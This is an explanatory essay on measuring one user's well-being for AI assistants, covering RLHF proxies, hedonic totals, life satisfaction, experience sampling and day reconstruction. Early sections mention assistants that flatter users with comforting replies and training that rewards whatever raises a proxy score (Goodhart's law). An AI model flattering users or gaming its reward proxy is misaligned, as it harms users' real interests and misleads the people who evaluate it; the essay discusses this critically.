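# Choosing measurable proxies for an individual user's well-being

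## What a proxy for one person's well-being has to do

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses this idea of "good for" to distinguish well-being from moral and aesthetic value. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people it reaches, but it may or may not be good for the giver. The term can apply to a whole life or to one period, so a person can have a good life with a terrible year in it.

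People now ask AI systems for help with their relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. A developer who wants a system to benefit a user needs a way to tell whether it does, but no instrument measures well-being directly. The developer can instead record a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for well-being, such as a rating, a mood or the answer to a question.

### Why an AI system needs a proxy

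Most AI assistants already depend on a kind of proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to pick the better of a language model's responses to a question. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score for how much people would like it. Then they adjust the first model so that its responses score higher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls this score a proxy objective because developers assume that what raters reward in a controlled setting matches what users will want.

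A rating of a single response is a poor guide to one user's well-being. The raters are mostly other people, and they judge a response on the spot. Even when the user does the rating, a choice between two responses reveals only what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) points out that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a rapid answer to real understanding. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar et al., 2026) gives the case of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be right on any given evening. Over several weeks, though, such replies can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation, a harm that ratings of single replies would miss.

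A developer could use a better proxy in three ways. The most ambitious is as a training reward, where the developer adjusts the system to raise the proxy, which makes the proxy a target. The developer could also train the system in some other way and use the proxy afterwards to check how users are doing. Third, the assistant could stop and ask the user about it when the score falls. Anderson and colleagues defend a version of each. They want opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, first for evaluation and only later, where researchers have validated them, for training. They also suggest that an assistant could watch for patterns such as repeated reassurance-seeking or lost sleep, then slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help.

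These uses differ in how good the proxy has to be. A trigger can be wrong fairly often, because a false alarm only means the user is asked one unnecessary question. A check has to be accurate, but the system isn't being optimized to raise it. A training reward is the hardest case, because training reinforces whatever raises the number, including things that do the user no good (Goodhart's law).

Timing also makes training harder, because training works best on plentiful, immediate signals and the effects of advice on someone's life appear late. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore propose short-term measures that might predict long-term flourishing, such as an immediate change in the user's sense of autonomy or competence, or whether the assistant helps the user finish a task while also building their skill to do it alone. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) calls for indicators that companies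 can track in real time, on the ground that most cannot wait for a lengthy study of how AI affects their workforce. Using such indicators requires evidence that the short-term measures predict the long-term ones, and that the long-term ones track well-being.

### What the proxy should stand in for

Philosophers disagree about what well-being is, and their disagreement affects which measure to choose. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces the standard division into three kinds of theory to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and argues for a broader classification.

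Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that could give a person the experience of writing a great novel when they hadn't written one. Many people say they would refuse to enter it.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they desire. Refined versions of the theory give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to what the person would want if fully informed. A standard test case, which John Rawls made famous, is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

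Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. Critics call this elitist, and one reply is to add autonomy to the list.

A hedonist will want to measure momentary affect, which is how good or bad a person feels when asked, and add it up over time to get what Kahneman called experienced utility. For a desire theorist, the natural measure is life satisfaction, a person's judgement of how their life as a whole is going. A desire theorist who focuses on informed desires has a reason to prefer stated regret or later approval, because people usually know more about a choice after living with it. An objective-list theorist will tend to prefer a flourishing scale, a questionnaire that scores several parts of a good life separately, though a person who reports having good friends may be wrong.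 Remembered experience doesn't clearly belong to any of these theories. A hedonist might accept it as an easily collected substitute for feelings that nobody recorded, and a desire theorist might treat it as a person's judgement of one episode.

This matching is open to dispute, especially for life satisfaction. Laukkonen and colleagues list it under hedonism, together with pleasure. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, a draft article from 2025, argues that it is not a hedonic measure, because it lets people judge their lives by whatever standard they hold. In its example, participant A scores 5 for positive feeling, 5 for negative feeling and 9 for life satisfaction, while participant B scores 8, 2 and 6. A hedonist must conclude that B is better off, but anyone who defers to people's own judgments of their lives must conclude that A is. The draft's position is more convincing, because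 if life satisfaction measured only pleasure, A's answers would have to be mistaken, and nothing about them suggests that they are.

### The five candidates

| Proxy | Typical question | When | Span of time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary affect | How good or bad do you feel right now? | During the experience | The moment of asking |
| Remembered experience (remembered utility) | Overall, how was it? | After the episode ends | The whole episode |
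| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life as a whole? | At any time, often before and after a change | Life as a whole, as it looks today |
| Flourishing scale | How strong is your sense of purpose? How good are your relationships? How is your health? | At intervals | The person's current state, one part at a time |
| Stated regret or retrospective endorsement | Do you wish you had chosen or been advised otherwise? Do you now approve of the help you got? | Days to months after a choice | One choice and its consequences so far |

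The fourth row covers several questionnaires that measure different things. *Optimising for Flourishing* describes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's approach as having six domains: happiness and satisfaction, health, purpose, character, relationships and finances. The psychologist Carol Ryff's list also has six entries, including purpose and relationships, but it has autonomy and personal growth instead of health and finances. A user who gives up a salary to go back to school could do well on Ryff's list and badly on VanderWeele's.

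### Three tests

Before an assistant can rely on any of these proxies, the proxy has to track something that matters to the person and be precise enough to use on that one person. If developers mean to train on it, a higher score also has to still mean a better life after a capable system has worked to raise it. A proxy can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, an assistant knows exactly whether the user pressed the thumbs-up button, but the press may have little to do with how the user's life is going.

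The first test is hard to pass, even for well-made questionnaires. In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) gave online participants a set of well-being scales and a scale for socially desirable responding, the habit of describing oneself in a flattering way. Participants who scored higher on this last scale also tended to score higher on all five types of well-being, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.49 after correction for measurement error. Some of this may be because contented people honestly agree with flattering statements, but some of it is probably people presenting themselves well.

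A measure with an excellent record can still fail the second test, because much of that record comes from large surveys. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, reports that close to 90% of OECD member countries collected data on life satisfaction by 2023, and it recommends such questions for monitoring societies and evaluating policy. These surveys average the answers of thousands of people, which removes most of the random error. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer on a ten-point scale carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The error in the average of *n* answers then has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.01 points for 10,000 people. For one person who answers once before a change and once after it, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. A survey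 of 10,000 people would therefore clearly detect a national rise of 0.1 points, whereas a rise of a full point in one user could easily be noise.

Even with better questions, proxies that agree across a population can disagree about an individual. In three studies with 504, 303 and 406 participants, Margolis and colleagues compared hedonic well-being, life satisfaction, desire fulfillment, eudaimonia (roughly, flourishing as a person) and a scale of wealth, sex, beauty and status. After correction for measurement error, the correlations among the five ranged from 0.50 to 0.79, with the highest between hedonic well-being and life satisfaction. If a researcher knew someone's hedonic score perfectly, then on the usual linear model the remaining spread in that person's possible life satisfaction would still be √(1 − 0.79²), or 61%, of the spread in the whole population. At a correlation of 0.50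 it would be 87%. This may not matter much when comparing two large groups, but an assistant that inferred one user's satisfaction from that user's mood would often be badly wrong. It would be wrong, for example, about the self-flagellating monk whom Margolis and colleagues imagine, who is completely satisfied with an unpleasant life.

Those correlations also come from comparing different people. They show that people who feel better than others tend to be more satisfied. An assistant needs to know whether one person's satisfaction rises in the months when that person feels better, which the three studies did not test.

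Averages can also hide opposite effects. If a course raises life satisfaction by a point for half of its students and lowers it by a point for the other half, the average change is zero, even though every student's satisfaction changed. The average may be enough for a ministry deciding whether to fund the course, but an assistant advising one student has to know whether the course would raise or lower that student's satisfaction.

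### An invented example: the evening course

In an invented example, a user takes a hard evening course of 40 two-hour sessions. All scores are out of 10. The user's mood is 4 during sessions and 6 on other evenings. Afterwards, the user rates the course 8. Life satisfaction is 7 both before and after the course. On a flourishing scale, purpose rises from 5 to 8 and relationships fall from 7 to 5. A month later, the user reports no regret.

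These measures don't settle what an assistant should advise if the user asks about another course of the same kind. Judged by mood, the course was a loss, with 80 hours spent at 2 points below an ordinary evening, but by the user's rating afterwards it was a clear success. The mood total leaves out any effect the course had on the rest of the week or may have in later years. The unchanged life satisfaction could mean that the course made no difference, that its good and bad effects cancelled, or that a single question is too coarse to detect its effects.

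Whether the flourishing scores show an overall gain depends on how purpose and relationships are weighted, and nobody has supplied the weights. If the two count equally, the 3-point gain in purpose outweighs the 2-point loss in relationships. If relationships count more than one and a half times as much as purpose, the scores show an overall decline. The user's lack of regret is evidence in favor of the course, but the user can only imagine how the 40 evenings would otherwise have gone, and a month is a short time to notice a friendship fading.

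An assistant trained to raise evening mood would steer this user away from a second course, while one trained to raise ratings afterwards would recommend it. One trained to raise life satisfaction would have no reason, based on the record, to do either. If the assistant instead used changes in the measures as a trigger for questions, the drop in relationships would be enough, even if part of it is error, for the assistant to ask whether the course took up evenings the user used to spend with other people, and whether the user minds.

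## The case for adding up how a person feels moment by moment

Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century English philosopher, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists kept that meaning through the nineteenth century, then gradually shifted to inferring utility from people's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, proposed keeping both meanings, calling the first experienced utility and the second decision utility.

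Economists dropped experienced utility because they thought feelings couldn't be measured and didn't need to be, since rational people choose what they will enjoy. Kahneman and colleagues dispute both reasons. They point out that people's ratings of sweet drinks and electric shocks, like ratings of loudness, vary with the strength of the stimulus in an orderly way that is similar from person to person. They also imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so the two have the same decision utility despite very different experienced utilities. An assistant that learned only from this patient's choices would have no basis for recommending the safe toaster.

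### From moments to a total

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would trace a person's pleasure as a continuous curve, with the area under the curve giving the person's total happiness. Kahneman and colleagues identified the assumptions one must accept for that area to be the right measure.

The theory starts with instant utility, a number for how a person feels at a given moment. It is positive when the feeling is pleasant, negative when it is unpleasant and zero when it is neither. A profile *f* records instant utility over an episode, so *f*(*t*) is the instant utility *t* hours after the start. *f* & *g* means profile *f* followed by profile *g*, *f* ≽ *g* means *f* has at least as much total utility as *g*, and *f* ~ *g* means the totals are equal. The theory has four conditions.

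| Condition | In symbols | A judgment it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutral time adds nothing | *f* & *0* ~ *f* ~ *0* & *f*, where *0* is a neutral stretch of any length | Scoring episodes by their average, which a neutral hour would pull toward zero |
| 2. Better moments never lower the total | If *f*(*t*) ≥ *g*(*t*) at every *t*, then *f* ≽ *g* | Scoring a walk higher because its first hour hurt more, when the rest felt the same |
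| 3. Separability | *f* ≽ *g* exactly when *f* & *h* ≽ *g* & *h*, and exactly when *h* & *f* ≽ *h* & *g* | Ranking one evening above another after a good week but below it after a bad week, when both evenings feel the same in either case |
| 4. Equal steps count equally | Raising *f* and *g* by the same amount for equally long leaves their ranking unchanged | Counting a rise from 2 to 3 for more than a rise from 8 to 9 |

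Suppose the first three conditions hold, along with some technical ones (any two profiles can be ranked, the rankings are consistent, and tiny changes in feeling don't cause jumps). Then there is a function *v*, which never decreases and has *v*(0) = 0, such that the total utility of episodes ranks them by

*V*(*f*) = ∫ *v*(*f*(*t*)) d*t*,

with the integral running from the start of the episode to its end. The function *v* rescales the ratings, in case a pain of −6 is more than twice as bad as a pain of −3. Conditions 1, 2 and 4 together give a stronger result, in which *v* is a straight line and the total is simply the area under the ratings.

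The proof divides a stretch of time into equal slots, with one level of feeling in each. Because of separability, the total can be written as a sum with one term per slot. By condition 1, a pleasant slot among neutral ones is worth the same wherever it falls, so every slot must use the same function. As the slots get narrower, the sum becomes an integral. The total therefore depends only on how much time is spent at each level of feeling, not on the order.

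Condition 1 also implies time neutrality, the principle that all moments have equal weight whenever they occur. If pain tomorrow counted for less than pain today, putting a neutral day before a pain would improve the total, which condition 1 forbids. Kahneman and colleagues defend time neutrality by saying that discounting reflects the viewpoint of a person deciding at a particular date, who gives the near future more weight, whereas a total isn't calculated from any date. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, add that a graduation can still matter more than an ordinary afternoon, because people look forward to it for years and recall it for years. The moments they spend doing so also count toward the total.

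The economist Ivan Mitrouchev is less sure about adding up momentary feelings. In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (2023), he imagines someone who feels −2 on getting up for work and 7 when playing with a cat in the evening, and who thinks the evening hours should count for more. But if the reason is that those hours are more enjoyable, the 7 already includes that. If the person would give them more weight even at equal enjoyment, they are weighing something other than feeling, and the disagreement is about hedonism, the view that only feeling matters to well-being.

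### Why prefer moments to memories

The strongest argument for this approach is that it requires less of the person answering. Kahneman and Riis compare "How was your vacation?" with "Does this hurt?" A person can answer the first accurately only by recalling many feelings correctly and combining them sensibly, giving long stretches more weight than short ones. The second requires neither step. People often recall and combine feelings badly. Under the peak-end rule, for example, they judge an episode largely by its most intense moment and its ending. With momentary reports, the person only says how they feel now, and a formula combines the answers.

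Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. The noise spoils only the memory of the symphony, because the half hour of pleasure has already happened, but people say that such an ending ruined the whole experience.

This is a good argument that momentary reports are better evidence of how the moments felt, but it doesn't settle whether the sum of those feelings is what matters. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion", which they think is true of some human outcomes but not all.

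Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, called the resulting measure "objective happiness" and defined it as a person's average instant utility over a period. The rule that turns reports into a score is objective, but the reports are still subjective. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova quotes his example of Helen in her critique, *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* (2005). Helen was objectively happy in March if she spent most of the month doing things she would rather have continued than stopped, and little time in situations she wanted to escape. On this definition, Helen can be wrong about whether she had a happy March, even though the score is calculated entirely from her own reports.

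An average ranks periods of the same length exactly as the total does, so using it for such periods doesn't conflict with condition 1, though it may seem to. The two can disagree when lengths differ. Two hours at 3 have a lower average than one hour at 4, but a higher total (6 against 4). An average is therefore fine for comparing one March with another, but comparing a long course with a short one requires totals.

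### The evening course as a sum

In the invented evening course, the user's mood was 4 instead of 6 for 80 hours, a loss of 160 point-hours.

The choice of zero point doesn't affect this comparison, because the course and the evenings it replaced are equally long. If 5 is neutral, the sessions total −80 and the ordinary evenings +80, still 160 apart. The zero point would matter if the episodes differed in length. On raw 0-to-10 ratings, an extra hour of misery rated 2 raises the total by 2 points, so the neutral rating has to be subtracted from each rating before they are added up.

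The sessions were a loss under any *v* that assigns a higher value to a higher rating. The size of the loss matters once there is a gain to compare it with. Suppose the course makes the user's job more interesting and lifts mood at work from 6 to 6.5. After 320 working hours, or eight 40-hour weeks, the gain offsets the loss of 160 point-hours. This assumes that every point on the scale is worth the same. If the drop from 6 to 4 is as bad as 3 of the points gained at work, because it crosses from pleasant to unpleasant, the loss is 240 point-hours and takes twelve weeks to offset.

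### Are the moments independent?

Most people first object that the order of experiences matters. In Mitrouchev's example, John plays football and then has a beer, rating the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he rates it 5, then rates the game −3 because he plays on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

The standard reply is that separability is about the order of feelings, and John has changed the order of events. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, similarly answer that eating dessert before the main course changes how much pleasure each dish gives. This seems right, because John's two evenings contain different feelings, so their totals ought to differ. Mitrouchev would restrict separability to episodes far enough apart not to affect each other, but the theorem doesn't need the restriction if each rating already reflects what came before.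 However, an assistant that forecast John's evening by adding his usual scores for football and beer could be off by 11 points if he had them in an unusual order.

A real counterexample to adding up moments would have the same feelings in a different order. Kahneman and Riis consider a 60-year-old woman who was much happier in either her thirties or her forties than in the other decade. They see no compelling reason why it should matter which decade was happier. Someone who thinks a life that improves is better than one that declines, even if the moments are identical, will disagree, and no data on feelings could settle the question.

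Anticipation and meaning cause more practical trouble, because they spread an episode's effects well beyond the episode itself. The user may dread Tuesday's session all Tuesday afternoon, or enjoy a difficult book two years later because of the course. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this by letting one outcome consist of several separate episodes, such as a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow. But it's hard to know where to stop counting, because the effects of a course may never quite end, and in principle only the total for the rest of the user's life would include them all. So the loss of 160 point-hours covers only the sessions, and the overall effect of the course, good or bad, remains unknown. Recording every later mood wouldn't fully solve this either, since nobody can record how the user would have felt without the course.

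### What one rating can leave out

During an evening session, a person may be tired, absorbed, worried about a parent and pleased to have understood something. Adding up feelings requires a single number for all of these. A person asked for a rating in class may also rate the class, and forget a worry they have had all day.

Kahneman and Riis concede that it may be too much to expect people to rate headaches, guilt and beautiful music on one scale, but note that questions about overall happiness or life satisfaction require something similar. They argue that people and other animals constantly have to choose between approaching and avoiding things, so the brain must have some common way of comparing them. They suggest asking whether the person is impatient for the current situation to end or would prefer it to continue. That question suits absorption and boredom as well as pleasure and pain,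 although they admit that the answer also depends on what the person expects to happen next. Alexandrova objects that finding an experience pleasant is different from wanting it to continue, since a person may find a drug's high pleasant and still want to escape it.

Kahneman wrote in 1999 that a purely hedonic concept of instant utility would be inadequate, and Kahneman and Riis count engagement and futility among the felt qualities of a moment. If the user's rating of 4 for the evening course reflects only cheerfulness, it may miss real absorption. The calculated loss of 160 could then be too large, or the course could even be a net gain. Asking about engagement separately would help, but someone would then have to decide how much engagement makes up for how much gloom, a question Kahneman and Riis leave open.

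### Can ratings from 0 to 10 be added?

This objection is older than the modern theory. Skyrms and Narens quote an anonymous reviewer from 1871 who saw no meaning in saying that a beefsteak and a glass of beer give pleasure in a ratio of five to four. Mood ratings raise the same problem. A user who answers 4 and later 6 has rated the second moment higher, but may not mean that the difference equals the difference between 6 and 8.

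Kahneman and colleagues answer this by using time to scale the ratings. Their first three conditions need only the order of the ratings and a trustworthy neutral point, and comparisons of duration then determine how much each rating counts. In Mitrouchev's illustration, if one minute at −5 is exactly as bad as two minutes at −3, then −5 counts for double −3, even though 5 is less than double 3. Skyrms and Narens compare this with how decision theorists measure the strength of preferences using gambles with different odds. Durations give a stronger scale than gambles do, because an episode of no length has a value of zero, so only the size of the unit is arbitrary, as with meters and feet. Skyrms and Narens also acknowledge that the idealizations, such as a person being able to rank every possible pair of episodes, are psychologically questionable.

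The reply works in principle, but it brings back some of the judgment that momentary reports were meant to avoid. Somebody has to judge how many minutes of mild boredom are as bad as one minute of humiliation, and the momentary ratings don't provide the answer. The user can at least make that comparison with both durations stated, which is easier than recalling and averaging a whole term. Measuring only one user also avoids one of the most disputed assumptions, that one person's 4 feels like another's, although the user's own 4 still has to mean the same in September as in June.

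### Choosing to feel worse for a goal

Even if every rating is perfect, a person may still have good reason to choose the lower total. Alexandrova describes a mountaineer who looks back on a long, grueling expedition and decides that it was as good as life gets, whatever the hour-by-hour record shows. She also describes a person who values family above gardening and wants the hours with family to count for more, even when the two feel equally pleasant. Weighting all moments equally is itself a judgment about what matters, and in these cases the person whose well-being is being measured rejects it.

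A hedonist can accept much of this. As *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* explains, hedonism allows that an unpleasant thing can be worth having when it produces enough pleasure to outweigh its badness. It claims only that nothing except good and bad experiences is good or bad in itself. Years of pride and good stories may make up for the expedition, and a better job may make up for the evening course. This is probably often true, and in those cases the mistake is to stop adding up the feelings too early.

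The reply no longer works if the mountaineer would make the same choice knowing that the lifetime total would be lower. The hedonist then has to say that the mountaineer is either mistaken or pursuing something other than their own well-being. Neither claim is absurd, since people do sacrifice their own good for other things. But an assistant that acted on this view would overrule a well-informed user on the basis of a contested philosophical theory.

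Kahneman later gave up the strong version of this view. Kahneman and Riis reject his earlier position that satisfaction ratings are merely flawed indicators of experienced happiness, partly because people care deeply about the story of their lives. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman went further and said he had gradually become convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives, not happy in the sense he had defined. This doesn't refute the theory, since what people want may not be what is best for them, but it is a reason not to try to raise a user's total momentary happiness without asking them first.

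Alexandrova thinks the measure suits some situations, such as a painful medical procedure, where little matters except how much it hurts. For more complicated cases, she suggests interviewing the person about the record and letting them revise it in light of their values. An assistant could do the same with the evening course by telling the user that their mood during the sessions adds up to about 160 point-hours less than it would on ordinary evenings, and asking whether the course is worth that.

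## How one person's feelings are recorded

Adding up momentary affect ideally requires a continuous record of how a person feels, but nobody can rate their mood all day, so researchers approximate the record in two main ways. In experience sampling, which health researchers usually call ecological momentary assessment, the person answers phone prompts several times a day about what they are doing and how they feel. In day reconstruction, the person divides the previous day into episodes and rates their feelings in each.

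### A week of prompts

Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics*, used a typical experience-sampling schedule. Their 90 participants, all Americans aged 50 or older, received six prompts a day for a week on their own phones. Each participant chose the earliest and latest times for prompts. The app divided that window by six and sent each prompt after a random gap of 0.75 to 1.10 times the result. For someone who chose 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., the gap was 90 to 132 minutes, so the person couldn't predict exactly when the next prompt would come.

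Participants had eight minutes to start answering, with a reminder halfway through. They reported where they were and who was with them, then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how happy and how dejected they had felt just before the prompt.

Because the prompts come at random times, one is about twice as likely to arrive during a two-hour class as during a one-hour lunch. A simple average of the answers therefore gives longer activities more weight, as a total of momentary feelings requires. This works only if the person answers every prompt or misses prompts at random. Schneider and colleagues' participants answered an average of 30 of their 42 prompts, or 71%.

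### A day divided into episodes

Experience sampling is expensive, interrupts people and rarely catches brief or unusual events. *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced day reconstruction to collect similar information in one sitting. Respondents thought of the previous day as a series of scenes in a film, then listed each scene's name, start and end in a diary they didn't have to hand in. For each episode, they then reported what they were doing, where and with whom, and rated 12 feelings from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Writing the diary first is meant to bring back specific memories, so that people rate what happened rather than what they generally believe about their lives. The whole questionnaire took 45 to 75 minutes.

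The study analyzed 909 employed women who had worked the day before. Each described an average of 14 episodes, which lasted about an hour each. The time-weighted average was 3.89 for positive feeling and 0.84 for negative feeling. Positive feeling was highest during intimate relations (5.10) and socializing (4.59), and lowest at work (3.62) and while commuting (3.45). Women under constant pressure to work quickly rated their enjoyment of work at 2.88, compared with 3.96 for those under no such pressure, but the two groups enjoyed their time at home about equally.

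Taking care of children scored 3.86, twelfth of the 16 activities. In earlier surveys, which asked people how much they enjoyed activities in general, time with children ranked at the top. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to the question asked. A parent can sincerely believe that they enjoy their children and still report that last night was a struggle. An assistant that asked a user "Do you like spending time with your kids?" would learn what the user believes in general, but very little about how they felt on particular evenings.

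### Scoring an invented day

Suppose the user taking the hypothetical evening course reconstructs a day that included a session. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only two feelings, each rated from 0 to 6.

| Episode | Hours | Enjoyment | Frustration or worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Commute to work | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Morning's work | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Lunch with a colleague | 1 | 5 | 0 |
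| Afternoon's work | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Commute home | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Dinner | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Evening class | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Television | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Multiplying each enjoyment rating by its hours, adding the results and dividing by the 16 total hours gives an average of 56/16, or 3.5. A plain average of the nine ratings would be 3.3, because it counts a half-hour commute as much as four hours of work.

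Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger also proposed a simpler score, the U-index (U for "unpleasant"), which is the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant. On this day, the user's strongest feeling was unpleasant during the two commutes and the class, which together took 3 of the 16 hours, so the U-index is 19%. If the user had spent two of those three hours watching more television, it would have been 1/16, or 6%.

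The U-index avoids some of the problems with adding up ratings because it depends only on which feeling in an episode was strongest. A user who never rates a feeling above 4 gets the same score as one who uses the whole scale, provided both rank the feelings within each episode correctly. But the score doesn't reflect how bad an episode was, so a class with frustration at 6 counts the same as one with frustration at 4. A small change in one rating can also change the score sharply. If the user had rated enjoyment of the class 5 instead of 3, the day's U-index would have fallen from 19% to 6%, while average enjoyment would have risen only from 3.5 to 3.75.

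The list of feelings matters too. In the 2004 study, tiredness while watching television averaged 3.54, but negative feelings such as worry and frustration averaged 0.58. Counting tiredness as unpleasant would reclassify many quiet evenings as unpleasant.

### Where the two methods disagree

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues treat experience sampling as the gold standard for judging day reconstruction. They found that average tiredness and negative feeling rose and fell over the day in much the same way under both methods. However, their experience-sampling data came from a different group, men and women in New York with stressful jobs, so the comparison can't show whether one person's reconstruction matches what that person felt.

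*A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method*, by Lucas and colleagues, describes two studies in which people reported on the same moments using both methods. The methods agreed well on how much time people spent in various situations and how people felt in them on average. Agreement on differences between people depended on the situation, and agreement on differences between one person's own moments was quite low.

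This is a problem for an assistant, which needs to know when its user feels better or worse. Some disagreement is expected because a prompt covers a moment and an episode rating covers an hour or so. But Lucas and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that people's expectations of how pleasant a situation is influence reconstructions more than they influence answers to prompts. If the user taking the evening course thinks of it as tedious, a reconstruction the next morning may partly record that opinion. Prompts during or just after the class would be better evidence of how it felt.

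Schneider and colleagues compared prompts with a single day reconstruction and with a diary in which participants rated the whole day each evening. The table gives the correlations between participants' scores.

| Score for each participant | Prompts and day reconstruction | Prompts and evening diary |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Average sadness | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| How much happiness varied | 0.54 | 0.68 |
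| How much sadness varied | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| How far happiness carried over from one rating to the next | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The reconstruction covered only one day, which might explain its weaker results. But the correlations hardly changed when the researchers used only that day's prompts, for the 71 participants with enough answers. This check isn't decisive, because a few prompts from one day are a noisy standard to compare against.

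The evening diary did surprisingly well. If a developer only wants to know how happy a user is on average, one question each evening may be almost as good as six prompts a day, and much less annoying. But the 0.95 figure comes from comparing people with each other, so it doesn't show whether both methods would record the same participant's bad day.

Another weakness of day reconstruction is that it relies on the times people write down, which become the weights. Cobb and Gross, in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*, found that episode lengths differed significantly between people who reconstructed a day and people who took notes when prompted. They suggest that reconstructed times may be less accurate. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 17 participants, divided among three methods.

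### Errors that come from asking repeatedly

People answer most prompts in most studies. *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors* (Williams, Lewthwaite and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis in which the typical study sent five prompts a day for a week, found average compliance of 81.9%. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies*, which covered 488 studies, found lower compliance in studies with more prompts or more days, and no relationship between compliance and how much participants were paid. An assistant that followed a user for a year would be asking for far more than a typical study does.

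Which prompts a person misses matters more than how many they miss. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in four European countries answered 63% of prompts on average, and their odds of answering were 23% lower at weekends than on weekdays. With that difference, someone who answers 65% of weekday prompts would answer about 59% at weekends, so the average of their answers would be weighted slightly toward weekdays.

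The gap can be much worse for one person. Suppose the user of the evening course always puts the phone away in class. The record then covers 14 of the day's 16 hours, only one of them unpleasant, and the U-index drops from 19% to 7%. Average enjoyment only rises from 3.5 to 3.6, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. The record is skewed in the same way if the user ignores the phone when upset. Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, note that statistical corrections can't fully protect against missing answers of this kind. In the evening, the assistant could ask about the missing hours, but the answers would again rely on memory.

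People also answer faster as a study goes on. Stone and colleagues describe a study that prompted 706 adults for a week, in which response times fell by 32%, mostly over the first nine prompts. Much of this probably comes from familiarity with the questions, which is harmless. But in another study they cite, the share of extremely fast answers, a sign of carelessness, rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. People interviewed after a study lasting many months said they had coped by answering quickly, and their answers had become more neutral, which in one user's record could easily be mistaken for a calmer life.

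Asking people about their feelings may also change those feelings. Some health programs rely on this kind of effect when they have people record their activity to get them to exercise more. An assistant that asks six times a day whether the user is worried may lead the user to notice worry more often, though Stone and colleagues say very few studies have followed such effects over time.

A related problem is initial elevation, in which people tend to give higher ratings at the start of a study than later, for no apparent reason. Four studies that Stone and colleagues review found small to medium effects for negative moods, and a study of several thousand students found a strong one, although other evidence conflicts. If an assistant starts asking about mood on the day it starts giving advice, the user's reported distress may fall over the next week even if the advice is useless. A developer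 could remove much of this false improvement by having the assistant ask about mood for a week or two before it gives any advice, or by using a comparison group that answers the same questions without getting the advice.

### Inferring feelings without asking

An assistant already has the user's messages, and a phone can also record voice, movement and calls. Inferring feelings from this data would spare the user from answering questions about them.

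So far, text alone has been a poor guide even for the easier task of judging whether a user liked a conversation. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a large-scale analysis, found that sophisticated text classifiers agreed only marginally with people's own satisfaction ratings, as reported in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025). People are often polite about answers that didn't help, and many leave without comment.

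Gooding and Grefenstette's method, TRACE, predicts a user's satisfaction from the shape of the conversation. It turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, so a conversation becomes a path. TRACE then measures features of the path, such as how far it drifts from the user's stated goal and how often the chatbot repeats itself, along with the timing of the messages. A statistical model learns how these features relate to satisfaction. The data were about 2,100 conversations whose participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

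The test was to predict which of two conversations had the higher rating, for users whose data wasn't used in training. Guessing would be right half the time. TRACE was right 68% of the time and a language model given the whole transcript was right 70% of the time, which is not a significant difference. A model that combined the two was right 80% of the time, so the path evidently contains information that the language model missed.

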